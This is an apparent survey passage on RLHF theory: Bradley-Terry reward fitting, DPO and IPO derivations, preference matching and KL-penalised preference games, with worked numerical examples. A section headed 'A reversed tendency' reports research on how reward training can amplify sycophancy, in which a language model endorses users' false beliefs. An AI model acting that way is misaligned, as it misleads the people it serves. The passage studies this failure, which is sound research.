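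Among the three responses that failed the triple-product test, a beats b 75% of the time, b beats c 75% and a beats c 80%. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted probabilities are about 70%, 70% and 85%. All three are wrong, but a's two fitted win rates still add up to 155%, as the condition on expected wins requires.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result with 16 artificial items. They built one set of preferences that followed BT and another that violated it but had the same projection. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the scores fitted to the violating preferences converged on the projection, with the typical error falling from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 for the preferences that followed BT.

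### Win rates and the choice of pairs

Developers often generate both responses in a pair by sampling from the same policy π. For this case, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, showed which feature of the true preferences survives the projection. The derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the score of a response z is proportional to

π(z) [P(z ≻ π) − P_BT(z ≻ π)]

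where P(z ≻ π) is z's true win rate against a response drawn from π, and P_BT(z ≻ π) is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. At the best fit this is zero, so the fitted model gets every response's average win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. Social choice theorists know this average as a Borda score.

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents. Munos and colleagues proved that if the fitted model is wrong about any pair, sampling the same responses in some other proportions will give different score gaps. They make one response in a mispredicted pair more common, which changes the other response's true average win rate and the average predicted by the old scores by different amounts, so the old scores no longer fit.

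Suppose, for example, that preferences form a cycle in which response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3. This can happen when people with different but consistent rankings vote. The table shows the fit under three ways of choosing pairs.

| Pairs that annotators compare | Scores of 1, 2, 3 | P(1≻2) | P(2≻3) | P(1≻3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | none exist | 67% | 67% | 33% |
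| All three pairs equally often | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random pairs, with response 1 drawn half the time and the others a quarter each | 0, −0.17, 0.17 | 54% | 42% | 46% |
| Only 1 with 2, and 2 with 3 | 1.39, 0.69, 0 | 67% | 67% | 80% |

Annotators' opinions are the same in both rows. With uniform sampling, every response wins half its comparisons, so all the scores are equal. When response 1 is the most common opponent, response 3 scores highest because it beats response 1, and response 2 scores lowest because it loses to response 1.

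In the last row, each of the two comparisons requires a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. Response 1 therefore leads response 3 by log 4, and the model predicts that it wins 4/5 of the time, when the true rate is 1/3. The projection result applies here, but the win-rate result doesn't, because the pairs do not come from two independent draws from one policy. The model fits both pairs that annotators compared perfectly, so a test set containing only those pairs would show no error. Developers would discover the error only by having annotators compare responses 1 and 3.

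Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise preference model largely avoids this dependence because it can learn each pair's probability separately. It still needs training data on pairs like those it will evaluate.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when BT holds, the choice of pairs affects how many comparisons developers need. Pukdee and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy as the share of test pairs it orders correctly, and traced this accuracy to two quantities.

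The margin is the true score gap between two responses. If the error in the fitted gap is smaller than the margin, the model still ranks the pair correctly, so wider margins allow larger errors. In a simulation, spreading the scores evenly for each prompt without changing the ranking widened the narrowest margins. This raised accuracy substantially with small datasets, but the gain shrank as the data grew.

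Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs can distinguish one set of scores from another. For any two score functions that disagree about the test responses, we can measure how much their predicted gaps differ on the pairs that annotators compared, and divide this by the size of their disagreement on the test responses. The connectivity degree is the smallest such ratio. If each response has its own freely adjustable score, the connectivity degree is zero when the responses split into two groups that no comparison links. For three responses, dividing a fixed number of comparisons equally among all three pairs gives twice the connectivity degree of dividing them equally between the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3).

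The bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity. In simulations, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons. Each reward model was a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B model.

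| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its narrower margins, which fits the theory that connectivity matters too. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The margins in the table come from the fitted models, so they may partly reflect how long training ran. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

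This advice serves a different purpose from Sun and colleagues' recommendation to compare responses that are close in reward, though the two seem to conflict. A lopsided pair shows clearly which response is better but gives a poor estimate of how much better it is. Whether developers need that estimate depends on how they use the score.

### Whether only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. If r is the true reward and r̂ the fitted one, they require that

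(r̂(x₁,y₁) − r̂(x₂,y₂)) (r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂)) > 0

for any two prompts and responses with different true rewards. They call this order consistency. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward satisfies it, including ones that badly distort the preference probabilities. If developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, such a transformation makes no difference to which answer they keep.

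This led to a simpler method that splits each pair into two examples, labels one response a winner and the other a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a prompt and a single response. The classifier's log-odds of "winner" serve as the reward. Developers can use almost any classification algorithm, including decision trees.

The classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent. The BT fit matches this same win rate when both responses in a pair come from one policy, and a higher BT score always means a higher average win rate. With unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, the two methods would therefore rank the responses to a prompt identically. Any difference in their performance must come from limited data or from the networks and training.

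Sun and colleagues compared them in more than 12,000 experimental setups. They varied the language model (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning), the dataset (Anthropic's helpfulness or harmlessness prompts), the method of selecting pairs, the number of annotations, the error rate and the type of reward model. They replaced human annotators with existing reward models, whose scores they treated as the true reward. The simulated annotators made more mistakes on pairs whose true rewards were closer, and their overall error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. To evaluate each fitted reward, they generated 500 responses to every test prompt, kept the one that it scored highest, and checked that response's true reward.

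The classifiers generally did better than BT, although BT did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers also lost less performance as labelling errors increased. In tests at one level of annotator reliability, they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 annotations.

The experiment also included comparisons between responses to different prompts, which typically differ more in quality. These comparisons improved the results, most of all when the responses to a single prompt were similar. They would also fix the otherwise arbitrary offset between the scores for different prompts. But the simulated annotator used a single scale for all prompts, so it could compare an answer about tax law with one about gardening as easily as two answers about tax law. The experiment gives no evidence that people can do the same.

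Selecting the best of 500 responses uses only the order of their scores, so the experiment could not show whether distorted gaps between scores do harm. The researchers left out PPO, the training method that most needs a reward model, because fine-tuning a language model for every setup would have cost too much. The experiment therefore leaves open whether getting the order right is enough for PPO.

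The mathematics indicates that it isn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse both uses of a reward. When developers keep the best of N samples, the result depends only on each response's rank among the reference policy's responses, which supports Sun and colleagues' argument. With the KL-penalised objective from RLHF, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

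so a score gap multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(gap/β). Suppose three responses are equally likely under μ, and β is 1. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give a policy that writes them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 have the same order but give a policy that writes the third response more than 99.9% of the time. Changing β can compensate if someone multiplies all the scores by the same number, but not if only some of the gaps have stretched.

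Distorted gaps can also change which policy looks best. Munos and colleagues describe three responses with scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a policy that must write the first response twice as often as the second. A strong KL penalty could approximate this restriction. Writing only the first two responses, in that ratio, gives an average score of 0.73, which is better than always writing the third. If the second response scored 2.00, the responses would rank in the same order, but the average would fall to 0.67 and always writing the third would be better.

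Order consistency is therefore enough when developers pick the top-scoring response, or maximise the reward with no penalty or restriction on the policy. KL-penalised training also requires the differences between responses' scores to be the right size.

### A reversed tendency

Gap sizes matter for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. Shapira and colleagues show that when the KL penalty is strong, training makes agreement with a false belief more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If BT holds, this happens exactly when annotators' log-odds favour the agreeing answer on average, over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer.

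If the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, the fitted reward can point in the opposite direction. One constructed example has two agreeing answers, *a* and *b*, and two correcting answers, *c* and *d*. The reference policy produces answer *a* 10% of the time, *b* 50%, *c* 30% and *d* 10%.

| Agreeing answer against correcting answer | True preference for the agreeing answer | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|
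| a against c | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| a against d | 12.6% | 50.2% |
| b against c | 35.6% | 47.0% |
| b against d | 98.0% | 57.6% |

Weighted by how often the reference policy produces each answer, the true log-odds favour agreement by 0.316. The fitted reward favours correction by 0.066.

The near-unanimous preference for b over d causes the reversal, because its log-odds of 3.9 is enough to outweigh the other three pairs. But annotators also prefer d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. Since b, d and c form a cycle, no scores can give b a large lead over d without contradicting the other preferences. The fitted model therefore predicts that annotators prefer b to d only 57.6% of the time.

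Agreeing answers win only 48.4% of these mixed comparisons on average, so annotators favour agreement by average log-odds but correction by average win rate. The fitted reward is higher for correction, consistent with the win rate, so the example doesn't show that BT reversed the majority's preference. The fit does reverse the preference measured by log-odds. Here that reversal discourages sycophancy, but swapping the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" gives an equally valid example in which it encourages sycophancy.

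Shapira and colleagues also prove that a reversal is impossible if the average log-odds are large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs. The guarantee is weak when some preferences are nearly unanimous. In their example, the average log-odds would have to exceed about 8.8, nearly thirty times the actual figure.

Their tests of public reward models show that rewarding agreement is common. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several samples made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. These tests don't show whether the higher rewards for agreement came from annotators' preferences or from a poor fit to them.

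### Reward models that reason first

Generative reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score, and this reasoning changes the likelihood. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write an assessment of one response, then asks it whether the response is good. The probability that the model answers "Yes" is the response's strength in the ratio form of BT.

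The assessment is random, and the preference data don't say what it should contain, so the strength has to be an average over all the assessments that the model might write. If p⁺ is this average for the preferred response and p⁻ for the rejected one, the likelihood of the annotator's choice is

p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

Suppose two assessments are equally likely, and the preferred response gets a "Yes" probability of 0.9 after one and 0.3 after the other, while the rejected response always gets 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so the likelihood is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Calculating this ratio for each assessment and then averaging gives 71%, but that average is the wrong objective.

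Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO) estimates the gradient of the correct likelihood from several sampled assessments. As in the ordinary update, the size of the step is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 25%. Within the preferred response's share of the update, each assessment is weighted in proportion to its "Yes" probability, so the first gets a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25. Training makes these assessments and their "Yes" answers more likely, and makes those for the rejected response less likely.

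Feng and colleagues found that, with a Llama 3.2 3B model, removing the factor for the wrong outcome lowered accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 70.5% to 59.1% for helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% for mathematics. An ordinary BT reward model scored 69.2% and 77.2% on the same tests, so the written reasoning helped more in mathematics.

However long the assessment is, each response gets a single strength that doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. If annotators compared all three pairs in the two-thirds cycle equally often, the best fit under BTPO would still predict 50% for every pair.

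## Reward-maximising objectives: RLHF, DPO and IPO

For a single prompt, which the formulas below leave out, the RLHF objective is the average score minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ μ)

If the policy can give any probability to any response, a few lines of algebra yield the exact optimum.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Writing out the KL divergence brings both terms under one average over the policy's responses:

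J(π) = β E[ log( μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ) ]

The numerator is the reference probability of a response, scaled up or down by its score. These scaled values don't add up to 1, so let Z be their sum over all responses, and define

π*(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*. The odds between any two of its responses are

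π*(y)/π*(y') = [μ(y)/μ(y')] × exp( (r(y) − r(y'))/β )

So far r can be any reward. If it comes from a BT model that fits the annotators, the score gap is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the preference probability P(y ≻ y'). The policy then multiplies the reference odds by (p/(1−p)) to the power 1/β:

| Preference for y over y' | Multiplier at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
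| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either of two responses, and 60% of annotators prefer the first. At β = 1, the optimised policy favours the first response by 1.5 to 1, the same odds as among annotators. At β = 0.1, it favours that response by about 58 to 1, so it almost never writes the one that 40% of annotators prefer.

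The reference policy can also outweigh the annotators' preference. If it writes y' 1,000 times as often as y, a multiplier of 58 still leaves y' about 17 times as likely as y. Such lopsided ratios are common in text. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled pairs of responses and found that the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and shrinks with each one.

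### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without first fitting a reward model.

The derivation runs the formula for π* backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy is optimal:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/μ(y)] + β log Z

This is no use on its own, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

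r(y) − r(y') = β log[π*(y)/μ(y)] − β log[π*(y')/μ(y')]

None of these steps uses the Bradley-Terry model. The assumption enters only now, when Rafailov and colleagues set the preference probability to σ(r(y) − r(y')) and insert the expression above. Maximum likelihood then gives a loss that contains the policy but no separate reward:

L(π) = − Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/μ(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/μ(y⁻)] )

BT makes the preference probability depend only on a score difference, so Z cancels, and it supplies the logistic curve. Z would also cancel under Thurstone's model, but the loss would be different.

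A policy identical to its reference predicts 50% for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the log-ratio gap (the difference between the two logarithms in the loss) is log 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, the predicted preference is then only σ(0.139), or 53%. To predict 60%, the policy has to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of 58, as in the table above.

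The quantity β log[π(y)/μ(y)] acts as an implicit reward, r̂(y). Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can represent any BT reward up to a constant for each prompt, so using the policy as its own reward model loses nothing. The gradient for one comparison is

−β σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) [∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)]

As in reward fitting, the size of the step is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

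Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO and RLHF with a BT-fitted reward have the same optimal policy even if annotators do not follow BT, as long as finite best scores exist. DPO therefore also projects the preferences onto the closest BT model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the departure from BT by adding up the true log-odds around loops of three responses, which is the triple-product test in logarithmic form, and averaging the squares of these sums. Under certain bounds on the preferences and scores, they prove that DPO's excess loss is at least proportional to this average, whatever the model's capacity.

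### Maximising a function of the preference probability

Azar and colleagues wrote these methods as special cases of one objective, which contains preference probabilities and no scores:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − β KL(π ‖ μ)

Here y comes from the policy, y' comes from a fixed opponent ν, usually the policy that generated the comparisons, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Each response y has an effective reward g(y), the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over the opponent's responses. The earlier algebra applies unchanged, so the best policy is proportional to μ(y) exp(g(y)/β).

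If Ψ is the log-odds function and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) equals r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over the opponent's responses y' gives r(y) minus a constant, which does not change the optimum. The objective is therefore equivalent to the RLHF objective, and by the previous derivation to the DPO objective, for any opponent.

If Ψ is the identity function, g(y) is w(y), the win rate of y against the opponent. Azar and colleagues call this case identity preference optimisation (IPO). The opponent now matters, even under BT. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the formula for IPO's optimum to show that μ sets the starting odds and ν determines the win rates that change them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes IPO as offline, meaning that it learns from a dataset collected in advance,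 and classes methods based on preference games, where the opponent can change, as online.

IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, since win rates exist for any preferences, including cyclic ones. But when both responses in a pair are drawn independently from ν, the Bradley-Terry fit depends on the annotators' preferences only through each response's win rate against ν. With unlimited data, DPO and IPO then use the same information about preferences, and if the reference policy is uniform, they rank the responses in the same order. They differ in how much more probable they make one response than another.

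For two responses that are equally likely under both μ and ν, IPO's odds are exp((p − 1/2)/β). The table compares these odds with DPO's, using a smaller β for IPO so that the two agree when p is near 50%.

| Preference for y over y' | DPO's odds, β = 1 | IPO's odds, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 99 | 7.1 |
| 100% | infinite | 7.4 |

### When the labels always agree

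The last row shows why IPO was proposed. If every annotator prefers y to y', the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy under the log-odds objective gives y' zero probability. The KL penalty can't prevent this, however large β is. Few preferences are unanimous across all annotators, but small samples of labels often are. If 80% of annotators would prefer y, three labels all agree 52% of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

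In DPO, a pair with one label contributes −log σ(βh) to the loss, where h is the log-ratio gap. This term falls to 0.01 at a gap of 4.6 when β = 1 and at a gap of 0.46 when β = 10, but in both cases it keeps falling as the gap widens. Unless conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap, β therefore affects how fast the policy moves away from its reference but not how far.

Training can also push reward models towards unbounded scores. Azar and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for RLHF in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels. Its score gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty in the next stage can still constrain the policy. DPO merges the two stages and so lacks this protection, although developers can stop training early.

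### Deriving the IPO loss

Maximising the win rate directly would require a model of win rates and a round of reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues avoided both by again working backwards from the optimum. Let u(y) = log[π(y)/μ(y)], so that the log-ratio gap is h(y,y') = u(y) − u(y'). At IPO's optimum, every pair satisfies

h(y,y') = (w(y) − w(y'))/β

The obvious loss is the average squared difference between the two sides, with both responses drawn from ν. Nobody knows the win rates, but each comparison comes with a label I, equal to 1 if y won and 0 if y' won. Azar and colleagues replaced w(y) − w(y') with I, which gives

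E[ (h(y,y') − I/β)² ]

Replacing w(y) − w(y') with I changes the loss only by a constant, even though the two can have different averages for a single pair. If all the responses are equally good, for example, I averages one half, while the difference in win rates is zero. These errors cancel across pairs. Expanding the squares shows that, apart from constants, the two losses differ only in the averages of h × I and h × (w(y) − w(y')). When y comes first in a pair, it contributes u(y) times its win rate to the average of h × I. When it comes second, it contributes −u(y) times its rate of losing. These contributions add up to u(y)(2w(y) − 1). The average of h × (w(y) − w(y')) gives the same total, because responses drawn from ν win half their comparisons against ν on average.

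Each comparison can enter the loss in both orders, once with label 1 and once with label 0. Averaging the two squares leaves, up to a constant,

L(π) = Σ ( h(y⁺,y⁻) − 1/(2β) )²

IPO pulls every log-ratio gap towards 1/(2β), whether the gap starts above or below it. At β = 1 the target is 0.5, which raises the preferred response's odds by a factor of 1.6. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which raises them by a factor of 148. If annotators disagree about a pair, their labels give targets with opposite signs that partly cancel, so a 60% preference at β = 0.1 gives an average target of 1. Some papers scale the loss differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses a target of 1/β, which is twice as large for the same β.

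### Evidence from bandits and language models

Azar and colleagues illustrated the difference with bandit problems, in which the policy chooses among a few fixed options without a prompt. In the simplest problem, option 1 always beats option 2, and the reference policy and the opponent are both uniform. DPO converges to always choosing option 1 at any β. IPO chooses it with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

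They then trained policies on three observed comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Over 18,000 training steps and ten repetitions, DPO converged to always choosing a, whatever the value of β. IPO's policy stayed closer to the uniform reference as β increased. Minimising the IPO loss by hand gives probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% for a, b and c at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1.

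Two further tests are less convincing. In one, DPO reportedly removes an option that never wins, but the printed dataset only compares the other two options, so neither loss depends on the removed one. In the other, with four options and β = 0.1, IPO picks option 4, which beats each rival 75% of the time. DPO picks option 1, which beats option 2 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, option 4 wins 75% of its comparisons and option 1 only about 50%, so the best BT fit puts option 4 first and DPO's optimum should too. The reported difference must come from something else, such as how the researchers drew the pairs or how long they trained.

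These tests were small, and Azar and colleagues left language models to future work. On language models, comparisons between DPO and PPO have given mixed results. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good, but Xiao and colleagues cite three later studies that suggest it is worse than RLHF with a reward model. Raheja and Pochhi report in their survey that PPO does better when the preference data are not diverse. They attribute this to coverage, because an offline method gets no signal about good responses missing from its dataset, while PPO generates new responses and scores them with the reward model. Their explanation applies to IPO as well, since limiting the gap between two recorded responses gives no information about responses outside the dataset.

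### What a log-ratio leaves free

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the probabilities of the two responses only through their ratio, so multiplying both probabilities by the same number changes neither loss, as Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. Suppose the reference policy writes each of two answers 10% of the time, and the trained policy writes the preferred one 1% of the time and the rejected one 0.1%. The ratio has risen from 1 to 10, as intended, but 98.9% of the trained policy's responses are now something else, which the comparison doesn't constrain. Wills and colleagues likewise warn that both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

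Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a unique minimum, but they assume that the opponent and the reference policy can produce exactly the same responses. Under that assumption, unlimited comparisons would link every response to every other. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many policies can fit it equally well, including ones far from the reference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty fails in both DPO and IPO. To fix this, they add a term that keeps training the policy on the data used to train the reference.

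The ratio is also relative to the reference policy, so a policy can fit it perfectly and still not make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss ranks a pair correctly only if the 1/(2β) margin outweighs the reference policy's bias toward the rejected answer. At β = 0.1, the margin multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred answer by about 148. If the reference policy wrote the rejected answer 1,000 times as often as the preferred one, the trained policy would still write it about seven times as often. A small enough β would reverse the order, but it would also weaken the penalty everywhere else.

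### Preference matching

All these objectives treat the preference probability as something to push up. Xiao and colleagues argue that the policy should sometimes reproduce it. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A policy that maximises the reward with no penalty writes the first answer every time. A preference matching policy writes the two in the ratio 51 to 49. For any number of responses, it satisfies

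π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(k)) over all responses k)

This is Luce's choice axiom applied to everything the model could write.

To find an objective with this optimum, Xiao and colleagues added an unknown regulariser R(π(y)) to the reward. At the maximum of E[r(y) + R(π(y))], every response must satisfy

r + d/dπ [π R(π)] = constant

A matching policy has r = log π + constant. Substituting this and integrating gives

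R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects the optimum, because the average of C₂/π under π is the same for every policy π. The average of the remaining term, −log π, is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. The objective is therefore to maximise E[r(y) − log π(y)], with no weight to tune.

The optimal policy under standard RLHF matches the annotators' preference odds only if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Any other reference policy distorts the result. If annotators prefer y 60% of the time and the reference policy already favours it by 9 to 1, RLHF at β = 1 gives odds of 13.5 to 1 instead of the annotators' 1.5 to 1. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the policy effectively ignores a minority's preference. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other common divergences does not remove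 the distortion.

The plain entropy objective failed in practice. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token it writes. On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, perplexity was 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with standard RLHF, and the matched model's text did not read naturally. The reward model gives even meaningless strings a finite score, and there are vastly more of them than sensible answers, so together they can receive most of the probability. This is the problem of the red and blue buses on a much larger scale. Suppose a good answer has strength 1 and each of 1,000 garbled ones has strength 0.01. The good answer beats each of them 99% of the time, yet a matching policy writes a garbled answer 91% of the time.

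The conditional version proposed by Xiao and colleagues applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference policy exceeds a threshold, and the usual KL term to the rest. In theory, the policy then matches preferences among the plausible responses. To test this, they took pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. At β = 1, the conditional version reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, still well above zero, the value for an exact match. At the threshold used for the Llama result, the model's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and its average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. Because the test compares the policy with the reward model, it can't show whether the policy matches people's preferences.

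The argument for matching is strongest when the split in preferences is useful information. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers prefer the vegan dish by 90% to 10% or reject it by 80% to 20%, and a policy that exaggerates every majority would misrepresent demand. A matching policy also continues to produce responses that only a minority prefers, which a policy trained at β = 0.1 would almost never produce.

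Rafailov and colleagues give an example against matching. If half the population believes a common misconception, a language model should learn about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept a similar limit and ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Someone then has to decide which prompts those are, because the preference probabilities alone can't identify them. A 60% preference can mean that four people in ten have different tastes, or that everyone wants the same thing and misjudges the answers 40% of the time. Matching reproduces the 60/40 split in both cases, even when the 40% consists of mistakes.

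## Preference games with a KL penalty

IPO maximises a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, so its result depends on the opponent. If the opponent produces only gibberish, a good answer and an excellent one both win nearly every comparison, and the objective barely separates them. Munos and colleagues replaced the fixed opponent with one that is also optimised to win.

### The game

One player picks a policy π and receives its win rate P(π ≻ π'), while the other picks π' and receives P(π' ≻ π). The payoffs add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Because both players choose from the same policies under the same rules, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy.

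Munos and colleagues added a KL penalty for much the same reasons as in RLHF. With the penalty, the first player receives

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π' ‖ μ)

and the second receives 1 minus this amount. The last term rewards the first player when the opponent moves away from μ, which keeps the total payoff constant. It doesn't affect the first player's choice, because it doesn't contain π. In effect, each player maximises a win rate minus a penalty on their own policy.

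### The equilibrium

Suppose the opponent's policy π' is fixed for a moment. Each response y then has a fixed win rate P(y ≻ π'), and the first player faces the same problem as in RLHF, with this win rate as the reward and τ in place of β. The best reply is therefore proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). The players are interchangeable and each has only one best reply, so at equilibrium both use the same policy:

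π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

The policy π appears on both sides of the equation because it depends on win rates against π itself. In general, the equation has no closed-form solution, whereas the RLHF optimum does. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write it in logarithms, as the reference log-probabilities plus the win rates divided by the penalty weight. They call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always.

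Only one policy can satisfy the equation. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both do. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = [P(y ≻ π₁) − P(y ≻ π₂)]/τ + constant

Now multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and add over all responses. The constant disappears because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The left side becomes KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁), and the right side becomes

[P(π₁ ≻ π₁) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂)]/τ

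The first and last terms are each one half, and the middle two add up to 1, so the right side is zero. Both divergences must then be zero, so the policies are identical. Munos and colleagues apply the same cancellation to both players' policies at once in their proof. Their only assumption about preferences is that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, so the equilibrium is unique even when preferences form a cycle.

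The equilibrium also limits how well any rival can do. Since no policy π can earn more than one half against the equilibrium policy π*,

P(π ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ [KL(π ‖ μ) − KL(π* ‖ μ)]

At τ = 0.1, a policy that is preferred to π* in 60% of comparisons must have a KL divergence from the reference at least 1 unit larger than that of π*. A policy whose divergence is no larger than that of π* is preferred to π* in at most half of comparisons.

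### Bradley-Terry preferences without a penalty

If the BT model holds, the highest-scoring response is at least as likely as any other to beat a given opponent. Without a penalty, and with every policy allowed, the equilibrium policy therefore always writes that response. A policy that sometimes writes a lower-scoring response loses to the equilibrium policy more often than it wins. Maximising the average score leads to the same policy.

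Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, extend this agreement to a family of objectives. Each objective maximises the average of h(P(y ≻ y')) against a fixed opponent, where h is a strictly increasing function. Under BT, the best policy is the same for every h and every opponent. Developers who could optimise perfectly, trusted the BT model completely and needed no penalty would therefore have no reason to prefer one of these objectives to another.

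### Bounded payoffs and unbounded scores

With a penalty, the objectives differ even when BT is exactly true. Consider two responses that are equally likely under μ, and let p be the probability that annotators prefer y to y'. If the policy writes y with probability q, the two win rates are

P(y ≻ π) = q/2 + (1 − q)p

P(y' ≻ π) = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)/2

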